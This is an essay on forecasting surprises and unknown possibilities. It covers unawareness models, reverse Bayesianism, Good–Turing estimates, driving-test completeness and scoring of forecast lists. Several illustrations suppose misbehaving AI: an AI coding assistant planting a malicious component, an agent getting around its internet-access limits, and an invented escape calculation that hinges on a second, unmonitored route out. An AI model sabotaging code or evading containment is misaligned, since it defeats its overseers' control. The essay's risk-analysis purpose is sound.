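Economists care about unawareness partly because people cannot write contracts about events they do not foresee. Dekel and colleagues mention a man who hires a builder and never considers that city regulations might forbid him to put the driveway where he wants it. Oliver Hart, an economist and expert on contracts, had said he failed to foresee this when planning his own home.

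The usual model of knowledge in economics starts with a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. In the basic version, a person knows an event if it happens in every state he considers possible. It is easy to represent in this model that Hart did not know the regulations would forbid his driveway. It is harder to represent that he also did not know that he did not know it.

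Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions for being unaware of an event:

- The person does not know that the event has happened, nor does he know that he lacks this knowledge.
- The person never knows that he is unaware of that particular event.
- The person is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A further standard assumption is that a person knows anything that is true in every state. Together with the three earlier requirements, it implies that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

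The proof starts by supposing that Hart is unaware of the regulations. The last condition implies that he is also unaware of this unawareness. The first condition then implies that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations. But he can never know that he is unaware of them, so the statement "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. By the assumption about knowledge, he therefore knows this statement, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that he does not know it.

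Weakening the assumption about knowledge does not help much. The weaker assumption is that a person knows only the obvious truths about things he is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". This still implies that someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states for the economist's description of what might happen and for the person's own description, which should be less complete if the person is unaware of something. They suggest adding states that represent the person's view, in which some statements are neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

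Some later writers doubt that the standard model must be abandoned. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but argue that it does not justify the 1998 paper's title. Some states in a model represent situations that the economist wants to describe, while others only represent what a person mistakenly thinks possible. Dekel and colleagues impose their conditions on every state. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the state that matters and the person is still unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model by revising the assumption that people know everything that is true in every state.

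Forecasters may still be able to expect surprises, and Dekel and colleagues say that people can know they are unaware of something. Their result is a reason for caution about listing outcomes, because a forecaster who gives five outcomes probabilities that add up to 100% leaves no room for a sixth, even if he suspects there is one.

Fritz and Lederman also separate three things that people mean by awareness: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory fails to notice that a dog did nothing during the night. He has the concepts to think of this, so Holmes only has to draw his attention to it. Someone who has never come across computers, however, lacks the concepts to think about their price. Steele and Stefánsson treat both cases as limited awareness, because either way the possibility plays no part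 in the person's decision. The difference matters to someone compiling a list, because a checklist or a good question can remedy inattention in a minute, while a missing concept may take decades of research to develop.

### What a new possibility does to the old probabilities

When forecasters do think of a new possibility, they have to give it a probability and lower the others. Karni and Vierø propose lowering the old probabilities in proportion, so that the ratios among them do not change. They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary Bayesian learning does the opposite, ruling possibilities out and raising the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

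Suppose a security analyst is working out how an intruder got into a company's network. She gives 0.6 to a stolen password, 0.3 to a flaw in old software and 0.1 to the catch-all. A colleague then suggests that an AI coding assistant may have added a malicious component to the company's programs. If the analyst thinks this deserves 0.04, she can take it from the catch-all, which falls to 0.06, and leave the other two alone. If she thinks it deserves 0.25 and wants to keep 0.05 for anything still missing, she has 0.70 left for the old explanations. Under the rule, she divides this two to one, as before, giving about 0.47 to the password and 0.23 to the software flaw.

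The rule does not determine whether she should assign 0.04 or 0.25 to the new explanation. In Karni and Vierø's model, a single new idea can also add several states. They build each state by assigning a consequence to every available action, so two actions and two possible consequences make 2², or four, states. Adding one consequence raises the number to 3², or nine, while adding one action instead raises it to 2³, or eight.

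Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the meaning of old evidence. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair becomes less likely relative to their being merely good friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has reasonably changed. Their scientific example is the special theory of relativity, which changed how confident physicists were in older claims about the speed of light.

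The same thing could happen to the analyst. Suppose she first thought a software flaw twice as likely as a stolen password, and then found a record of an employee's account logging in at three in the morning. She judged this record four times as likely if someone had stolen the password than if there was a software flaw. That moved the odds of a stolen password against a flaw from 1:2 to 2:1, which gave her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 left for the catch-all. Her colleague now mentions that the employee has an AI agent that uses his account at night for routine work, which she had never considered. The record would then be equally likely under either explanation, so the odds return to 1:2. If she keeps 0.1 for the catch-all, the probability of a stolen password falls to 0.3 and that of a software flaw rises to 0.6.

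Defenders of the rule can reply that the example does not fit their model, in which the new possibilities are alternatives to the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may hold in such restricted settings. They also keep a limited version of it for cases in which the new possibility is not evidence for or against either of the old ones being compared. This seems right, but a forecaster cannot tell beforehand whether a possibility she hasn't thought of will be such evidence. Her other probabilities can therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 even if she assigns 0.1 to the catch-all. In the example, the probability of a stolen password fell by 0.3 while the catch-all did not change.

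### Whether "something else" can have a probability

Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can sensibly give the catch-all a probability. Scientists judge a theory by how well it fits the evidence, for example, and a theory that nobody has formulated does not seem to fit any. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon complained of the catch-all's "utter intractability".

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson replies that people can know useful things about a possibility without knowing what it is. In her main example, a man who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If he knows the giver loves experimental literature, he has good reason to believe the book is neither. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories later turned out to be false may expect the true theory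 to be one nobody has proposed yet.

De Canson also doubts that listed possibilities are always easier to judge. A physicist might tell a layperson that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity. The layperson understands neither, so the names are no clearer to him than "some other theory". Many readers of a technical list of AI risks probably have the same problem.

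Steele and Stefánsson instead doubt that anyone can grasp "all the other ways the world might be", since this would require a view of every possibility, including those the person cannot describe. Their general model therefore includes only the possibilities a person is aware of. They add a "subjective catch-all" for people who suspect they have left something out, but it covers only what those people think they may have missed.

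In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson objects to limiting a model to the possibilities a person can name. Suppose someone can name only two kinds of film, comedies and thrillers. If these are the only possibilities in the model, he must be 100% sure that tonight's film is one or the other, and standard decision theory then implies that he should bet his life on it. This is absurd, because being unable to name another kind of film is different from believing that there isn't one. De Canson would include a catch-all possibility whenever a person does not regard a further possibility as impossible, even if the person isn't thinking about it at the time.

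The two sides have partly different aims. Steele and Stefánsson want to describe decisions from the point of view of the person making them, and some people do forget that they might have missed something. De Canson is asking which bets a person should accept. Her standard is the better one for a published list of surprises. If the compilers give probabilities that add up to 100% without a catch-all, they have in effect offered to bet everything on the list being complete, and hardly any of them would make that bet.

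### Anticipating awareness growth

Steele and Stefánsson use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility, and they argue that people can expect this to happen without knowing what the possibility will be. They represent such a person's decision in a table with a column for each event she has considered and a last column headed "??", which gets a probability and a value like any other.

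Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan in every scenario she can describe and still reject it. Suppose these scenarios have a total probability of 0.9 and an average benefit of 10, while the unknown column has a probability of 0.1 and an average value of −120. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120, or −3, so leaving the climate alone, with a value of 0, is better. She can justify this choice without a vague appeal to caution. But the result depends on the two numbers in the unknown column, and if the average value there were −80, she should approve the plan.

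Steele and Stefánsson offer one constraint on such numbers, which they call Awareness Reflection. If nothing will change except that a person becomes more aware, her probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In their example, someone planning a trip to the beach gives 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she has not thought of. Suppose she expects to give this other weather either 0.1 or 0.5 once she knows what it is, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 0.3, so her present 0.2 is too low. A clever bookmaker could exploit this, because she would now sell for 20 cents a bet that she expects to value at 30 cents later.

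*Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022) applies a similar principle to judging how good or bad an outcome would be. A person deciding whether to have a child cannot fully imagine being a parent. The paper suggests that she ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge the result. According to the paper, the principle may rarely apply, since she needs some idea of what her later judgments could be.

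Awareness Reflection is a test of whether a person's beliefs contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who says that he always underestimates the probability of the catch-all should raise it now. But the principle can't be used to choose a starting probability. Karni and Vierø (2014) show how to use a person's choices to infer the probability he gives to discovering something unknown. An economist can use this method to learn what the person believes, but not whether he has good grounds for it.

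The best basis for an estimate is usually a record of similar cases. If investigators found a cause missing from the original list in 6 of 30 earlier break-ins, the security analyst should probably start with a probability nearer 0.2 than 0.1 that the cause is missing from the list this time. Statistical methods can refine such a count. Steele and Stefánsson say that people should expect more gaps when a situation is new or very complex, especially if they have missed things in equally complex situations before. Knowledge about the source can also help, as it did with the wrapped book.

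All of this evidence has weaknesses. It is often unclear which earlier cases are similar enough to count, and a record contains only the surprises that somebody eventually noticed. New technologies have the shortest records, although people have the most reason to expect surprises from them.

Past surprises are probably a better guide to whether more will come than to whether they will be bad. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker might expect harm from the unknown effects of a new technology, because such effects have disrupted nature and society before. One of their examples is the early industrialists, who did not foresee climate change. But they also mention the scientists who linked computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, when most people could not foresee that almost everyone would carry a connected computer in a pocket. Most people would consider the spread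 of pocket computers a mixed result at worst.

### Systems more capable than the forecaster

Some writers on AI argue that the actions of a system more capable than the forecaster are especially hard to name in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains this with chess. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play those moves yourself and would be just as strong. So you can predict that the stronger player will win even though you can't predict every move.

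The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses a proof by contradiction to argue that no person could predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict them all, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The argument resembles Popper's argument about future discoveries, but it concerns choices instead of knowledge.

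The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a forecaster could still predict many of them. When a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as well as a world champion can. The proof also assumes that the forecaster works without help. Someone who runs an identical copy of a chess program, with the same settings and no randomness, can predict all its moves without becoming any better at chess.

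Failing to predict an action is different from failing to list it. A typical chess position allows about 30 legal moves. A beginner who writes them all down will have listed the move that the strongest program is about to play, even if he can't tell which one it is. The move is a known unknown for him. It would be an unknown unknown only if it depended on a rule he had never learned, such as the pawn capture called en passant.

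Outside games, nobody has a complete list of possible actions. A system that understands computer networks or chemistry better than the forecaster may be able to use methods he has no concept of. The argument from greater capability is strong in these cases because the forecaster lacks the concept, not because the system is better at choosing. A less capable system, or an ordinary criminal with specialist knowledge, could surprise him in the same way.

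Yudkowsky's claim that results are easier to predict holds up well when people know how strong the players are. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or 99%. But before a system has a record, people may not know that it is stronger. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol expected to beat the program AlphaGo five games to nil or four to one, but he lost four to one. A year later, AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, surprised far fewer people.

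The forecaster also has to know what the system will aim for. In chess the rules define the goal, but an AI agent may pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and a more capable agent is more likely to achieve that goal too. Some tasks also limit what any system can achieve, however capable it is. For example, no system can beat a child who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because correct play guarantees at least a draw.

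A contributor can reasonably list "an AI agent gets around the limits on its internet access to finish a task" without knowing how the agent would do it. The description is coarse, but it gives a security team something to prepare for, and the contributor could base a probability on tests of what the agent can do and on what its training rewards. Without such evidence, the probability would be a guess based only on the system being clever.

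## How to measure what a list leaves out and what it tells

Forecasters cannot name the events missing from their lists, but they can use a record of past cases to estimate how often such events will occur. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He and a colleague there, the mathematician I. J. Good, solved it with the Good–Turing estimate, which requires a single division.

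### The Good–Turing estimate

The chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet in the record roughly equals the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of cases in the record.

In an invented example, a researcher collects 200 AI incidents and sorts them into kinds, such as chatbots that give dangerous medical advice or face recognition that leads police to the wrong person. Fourteen kinds appear only once, so the estimated share of the next incidents that will be of a new kind is 14/200, or 7%.

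This works because an incident picked at random from the record can stand in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 199 incidents only if that kind appears exactly once in the record, which is true of 14 of the 200. The next real incident will be compared with 200 earlier incidents instead of 199, which makes almost no difference.

If kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it is absent from n cases and then turns up in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the next case is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds that appear once, divided by n, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The two sums are close because their terms differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds contribute almost nothing to either sum.

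An estimate from 200 incidents is still rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of incidents. For 200 incidents, the typical error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 7% could be 2% or 12%. Most real distributions produce smaller errors than this, but guaranteeing a typical error of one percentage point would take about 6,000 incidents.

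The 7% is also a probability, not a count of missing kinds, and it could be spread over ten kinds or ten thousand. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like a biologist's search for new species, estimates the number of undiscovered kinds with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. The formula squares the number of kinds that appear once and divides the result by twice the number that appear twice. If 14 kinds of AI incident appear once and seven appear twice, this gives 14²/(2 × 7), or 14 undiscovered kinds. This estimate is a lower bound, so the real number may be much higher.

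Neither figure measures harm. The next new kind of incident could be a mislabelled photograph or a catastrophe, and Taleb's objection about the size of events applies to both calculations.

### When the estimate fails

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If the researcher collected her 200 incidents when most AI systems only answered questions, those incidents are a poor guide to systems that send e-mails and make payments. She can partly check for this by counting new kinds of incident each year. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post on self-driving cars, recommends such a count as a safety metric. It distinguishes surprises, which the engineers did not know they had to handle, from ordinary bugs, which are failures to build what they intended. If surprises become more frequent, either the car has got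 worse at dealing with the unknown or the world has changed. A team that ignores near misses will record too few surprises.

The cases also have to be independent. If someone entered every incident in the database twice, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero even though the world hadn't changed. News coverage can have a milder effect of the same sort, because journalists look for similar incidents after a striking one.

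Choosing the categories is the most awkward problem for AI. If incidents are described in enough detail, each one is unique, so all 200 kinds appear once and the estimate is 100%. If the only category is "AI went wrong", the estimate is 0%. The researcher's 7% depends on how broad she made her categories. A sensible rule is to put two incidents in the same category if the same precaution would have dealt with both, but people will disagree about particular cases.

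Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used Good–Turing reasoning to estimate how much of a machine learning system's work would consist of situations with too few examples in its data. The estimate depended heavily on how the situations were categorized. One dataset came from movement sensors worn by two people, cut into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each addition put a larger share of the data in kinds with too few examples. With a still finer description of movement data, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples.

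Pal and colleagues got about 95% again from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence that the method works across fields. The match may only show that they divided both datasets very finely. Each five-second window also overlapped the next by half, so the windows were not independent. For these results they used the observed frequencies, which give no weight to a kind that never appeared. Their figures therefore measure thin coverage of known situations better than they measure unknown ones.

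### Completeness in tests of automated driving

Engineers who test automated cars face a practical version of the same problem, because they need to know when they can stop collecting traffic situations. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete the set.

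Engineers start with the known types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and the frequency of each. They then add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a frequency of, say, one scene in 1,000. A computer draws scenes at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times to find how many scenes are enough in 95% of the runs. If the engineers have collected more scenes than that and found nothing new, they have probably not missed any type at least as common as the imaginary one.

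Three of the four distributions that Hauer and colleagues tried required about 3,000 scenes. A direct calculation gives nearly the same number, since the chance of missing a one-in-1,000 type in n scenes is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at n = 2,995. The fourth distribution required 46,007 scenes because some of its known types were as rare as one in 10,000, and the simulation runs until those have appeared too. Three of the four distributions were invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence of whether any real carmaker has finished testing.

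In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) tried the method on drone recordings of German motorways, using a machine-learning system to sort the scenes into categories. The one-in-1,000 test required 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. Their training set had 9,841 scenes, so by this test it would be complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128.

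The number of categories hardly mattered when the imaginary type was as rare as one scene in 100,000. All three versions needed about 300,000 scenes, because the imaginary type was usually the last to appear. Roßberg and colleagues had balanced their data so that changing lanes to the left or right and staying in lane were all about equally common. Real drivers mostly stay in their lane, so the frequencies in the simulation differed from those on a real motorway.

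These methods estimate how much a list leaves out but don't help anyone find what is missing. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for it. Experts first list the conditions they think make a laser sensor miss objects, such as reflections or one vehicle hiding another. The researchers build a statistical model from this list, run it on recorded drives and pick out the scenes to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The experts then study those scenes for a cause they left out, perhaps dense traffic, and add it to the model. Compilers of AI surprises could do much the same by going through the past year's incidents and asking which were most surprising given their last list.

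*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous situations have a heavy tail, with very many kinds that are each very rare, a company may not be able to afford to find enough of them. By the arithmetic above, it takes about three million scenes to rule out, with 95% confidence, a type that occurs once in a million scenes. Compilers of AI lists are much worse off than carmakers because their records are short.

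### When the model itself may be wrong

Compilers also leave out events they have thought of but consider practically impossible. Such a judgment usually depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the calculation is sound. The full probability of an event X is

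P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total chance of the catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

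In an invented example, a developer calculates that an AI agent has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping its test environment this year. The calculation assumes that the agent can reach the internet only through one monitored gateway. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this or some other assumption is false, and a 2% chance of an escape if one is. The total chance of an escape is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.00101, roughly one in 1,000. Halving the calculated risk by improving the gateway would reduce that total by less than half a percent, so checking for a second route to the internet would be a much better use of the developer's time.

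For most reports, the chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Most of those were slips in rounding or copying, and many would not have changed a conclusion. To estimate the chance of a serious flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest separately judging whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. If the chances are 99%, 95% and 99%, for instance, the whole argument has a 93% chance of being sound.

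When the calculated risk is 40%, a mistake in the calculation could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any correction raises it. For the same reason, accounting for a report's possible flaws lowers the probability of an event reported as almost certain.

A more worrying objection is that no argument can prove its own soundness, so some doubt always remains. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But in practice two safety analyses often share assumptions, especially when the same company commissions both, and then the second reduces the doubt much less.

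Physicists have sometimes quoted risks far smaller than any argument can support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were only one in a trillion, the risk from that possibility alone would exceed 10⁻⁴⁰ unless the chance of disaster given a flaw were 10⁻²⁸ or less. This doesn't make the collider dangerous.

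The hardest term in the formula to estimate is P(X | model wrong), the probability of X in circumstances nobody has described. The catch-all raises the same difficulty. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are usually unattainable, but argue that crude ones are good enough to show that a calculated probability is misleading. The correction matters much less for items already on a list. For example, if an item has a calculated probability of 10%, and there is a 5% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 30%, the corrected probability is 11%. Compilers should therefore spend most of this effort on the items they rejected.

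### Hits, coverage and luck

The simplest way to judge a list is to count how many of its items happened by the end of the year. For a single list, this count depends mostly on luck. If a list has ten independent items, each with a true 10% chance of happening, one will happen on average. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none happens, a 39% chance that exactly one does, a 19% chance of two and a 7% chance of three or more.

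A worse compiler might also claim 10% for each of ten items when the real chance is 3%. He would get no hits 74% of the time, only about twice as often as the good compiler, so a list with no hits is weak evidence that its compiler is bad. The difference becomes clear after a hundred items, when the good compiler should have about ten hits and the bad one about three, but a compiler who publishes ten items a year would need a decade to get there.

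Many AI items are not independent either. If all ten depend on the same jump in capabilities, then in the extreme case they all happen or none does. The average is still one hit a year, but the list will have no hits in 90% of years and ten in the rest. Anyone who looks only at a year with ten hits will overestimate the compiler's skill.

A list's hit rate is the share of its items that happened. A list of unlikely events should have a low hit rate. If eight of ten events given a 10% probability happen, those probabilities were badly wrong. Coverage is the share of important events that the list included. Suppose a ten-item list contains one of the year's five biggest AI events and nothing else on it happens. Its hit rate is 10% and its coverage is 20%. If the compiler had added 90 more items and only three of them had happened, all among the five biggest events, coverage would have risen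 to 80% and the hit rate would have fallen to 4%. Because a compiler can raise coverage by adding items, it means little unless the lists being compared are equally long or the compiler has to give every item a probability.

Coverage is also harder to measure than hit rate, because someone has to decide which events were important. A judge who has just read the list will tend to remember the events on it. It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the list choose the year's main events, then compare the two. Where a good record exists, Good–Turing estimation can forecast coverage. In the invented example, a list of every kind of incident in the researcher's record should cover about 93% of the next incidents, as long as the process stays the same and every incident counts equally.

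Vague wording makes both measures unreliable. Suppose each of ten items has a 10% chance of happening each year on a strict reading and a 30% chance on a generous one. A strict judge finds nothing in 35% of years, but a generous judge finds nothing in only 3%, so the compiler can nearly always point to a success. Writing resolution criteria in advance prevents most of this, but even professional question writers can't prevent all of it, and the results take a long time to arrive. Prieto (2023) looked at 111 questions about AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Some of the other 42 were not due yet, because the longest questions ran for more than six years.

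A hit also has to be compared with the base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway. "A large technology company will suffer a serious data breach" may come true every year, so listing it takes no insight. The same is true of forecasts that a disaster will not happen, like several of UnHerd's successes, because most possible disasters don't happen in most years.

The Brier score allows a more exact comparison, although it is not very sensitive to rare events. If one of ten items happens, a forecaster who gave every item 10% scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10, or 0.09. A forecaster who gave every item 0% scores 0.10, which is almost as good. A forecaster who gave 40% to the item that happened and 5% to each of the others scores 0.04. Only the last forecaster knew more than how often such surprises happen on average.

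### What it is worth to learn that a surprise has happened

A list can be useful even if nothing on it happens, because readers may learn from its items what to watch. An item's usefulness for this depends on its connection to something the reader cares about.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to some target event, such as a government halting the sale of a certain kind of AI system. She gives 10% to a surprise on her list, such as a serious accident, and would raise the target to 60% if it happened. These probabilities also determine how likely she should think the target is if the accident doesn't happen. The accident accounts for 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 of the target's 0.20, so the remaining 0.14 must come from the 90% of cases without an accident. That gives 0.14/0.90, or about 15.6%, so each year without an accident is weak evidence against the halt.

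Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At 20%, the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. If the accident happens, it rises to 0.971 bits, because 60% is closer to 50% than 20% is. If the accident doesn't happen, it falls to 0.624 bits. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.624, or 0.658 bits. Learning whether the accident happened therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.064 bits on average, or 9%.

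An item that has the same 10% probability but is unrelated to the target is worth nothing, however dramatic the event would be. The table adds two more invented items for the same target, which has a 20% probability.

| Listed item | Its probability | Target if it happens | Target if it does not | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 10% | 60% | 15.6% | 0.064 bits |
| Unrelated surprise | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
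| Ordinary setback | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.047 bits |
| Rare but nearly decisive event | 1% | 95% | 19.2% | 0.020 bits |

Watching for the ordinary setback is more than twice as informative as watching for the rare event, even though the setback would hardly deserve a place on a list of surprises. The rare event would settle the question almost completely, but a forecaster who watches for it will usually see nothing and learn very little. Forecasters can use such comparisons to choose which questions to ask. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) mentions that Tetlock's team is mapping uncertainties about AI into conditional trees for a similar purpose.

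Bits measure a change in belief, which may not change a decision. Suppose the halt would cost a company 100 and a precaution that costs 30 would prevent the whole loss. At a 20% chance of a halt, the expected loss is 20, so the company does nothing. If it can wait to see whether the accident happens, it will buy the precaution if it does and otherwise accept an expected loss of 15.6. The average cost is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 15.6, or about 17, so the information is worth about 3. If the precaution cost 70, the company would not buy it even after an accident, and the same 0.064 bits would be worth nothing. The information would also be worthless if it came too late to act on.

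All these numbers depend on the 60%, and most published lists give no such figure. A contributor who writes only "a serious AI accident" leaves readers to guess what to conclude if one happens.

### Forecasting one's own revisions

A forecaster with such numbers can estimate how much her forecast will change. In the example, it has a 10% chance of rising by 40 points and a 90% chance of falling by 4.4 points, so it will move by about 8 points on average. But the expected rise and fall cancel, because 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15.6% is about 20%, her starting forecast.

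A consistent forecaster's forecast today should already equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make later. Steele and Stefánsson apply the same requirement to people who expect to become more aware. She can still expect to lower her forecast more often than she raises it, since she will move down in nine cases out of ten, but the average change she expects should be zero.

Forecasters on Metaculus have tried to predict such a change for AI. In August 2018 a user named Tamay asked, in *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, whether the site's forecasts would move suddenly on another question, which was about whether machines would match human experts in a test of physics, mathematics and computer science. The exact rule appears in *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a copy of Tamay's question on the prediction market Manifold. The odds, p/(1 −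 p), had to triple within some two-month period, both in the community's forecast and in Metaculus's own combined forecast. A rise from 60% to 81.8% or from 90% to 96.4% would count. In late 2024 Metaculus showed a community forecast of 80% from 526 forecasters.

The forecasters thought that a sharp rise was likely but had not yet raised their forecasts to match. Whether this is inconsistent depends on what else they expected. Suppose a forecaster is at 60% and sees an even chance that her forecast will jump to 81.8% in the next two months. If it doesn't jump, it must fall to 38.2% on average, so that the two outcomes average 60%. She could give the jump at most about a 73% chance, and only if her forecast would drop to zero whenever the jump didn't come, so a 90% chance would be impossible.

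These limits apply to a single two-month period. Tamay's question covered every such period before the other question closed, so the odds could fall for a year and then triple from a lower level. An 80% chance of at least one tripling is therefore compatible with consistent forecasts. It is a prediction that opinion will be volatile and does not imply that opinion is too low today.

A crowd also doesn't have to be consistent in the way one person should be. Its members may be slow to log in and change their forecasts, so an outsider can reasonably expect the community's forecast to rise while his own, already higher, stays the same. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* suggests that if AI progress has generally surprised the community, its members should update their forecasts. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most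 experts.

Repeated surprises in the same direction are a reason to check for bias, but counting them isn't enough to establish it. A well-calibrated forecaster who follows ten unlikely events may lower nine forecasts slightly and raise one a lot. Somebody who counted only the directions would conclude that her forecasts tended to be too high, so the sizes of the revisions have to go into the average. The surprises of 2022 and 2023 also had largely the same cause, since better language models raised scores in law, mathematics and programming at about the same time. Dozens of forecasts that were too low in those two years may therefore be little more evidence of bias than a single one.

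## Experiments on how people judge incomplete lists

Few people who compile lists of surprises have a long enough record for a Good–Turing estimate, so most judge intuitively how much their lists leave out. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly with car faults, quiz questions and project plans. Participants usually gave too little weight to what was not in front of them, and experience only partly corrected this.

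### The car that would not start

Engineers work out how a complex system might fail with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when whole branches are missing.

The failure was a car that would not start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with more specific causes under each, and a seventh category called "all other problems". The participants, all college students, imagined 100 trips that began late because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each category had caused. One group saw the full diagram, and two other groups saw diagrams with three branches missing. All participants were told that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

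Anyone who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table gives the average shares, which the same three psychologists reprinted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Category | Full diagram (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief missing (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
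| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, "all other problems" should have gained 39 percentage points, but it gained about six. Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% without any new information about batteries.

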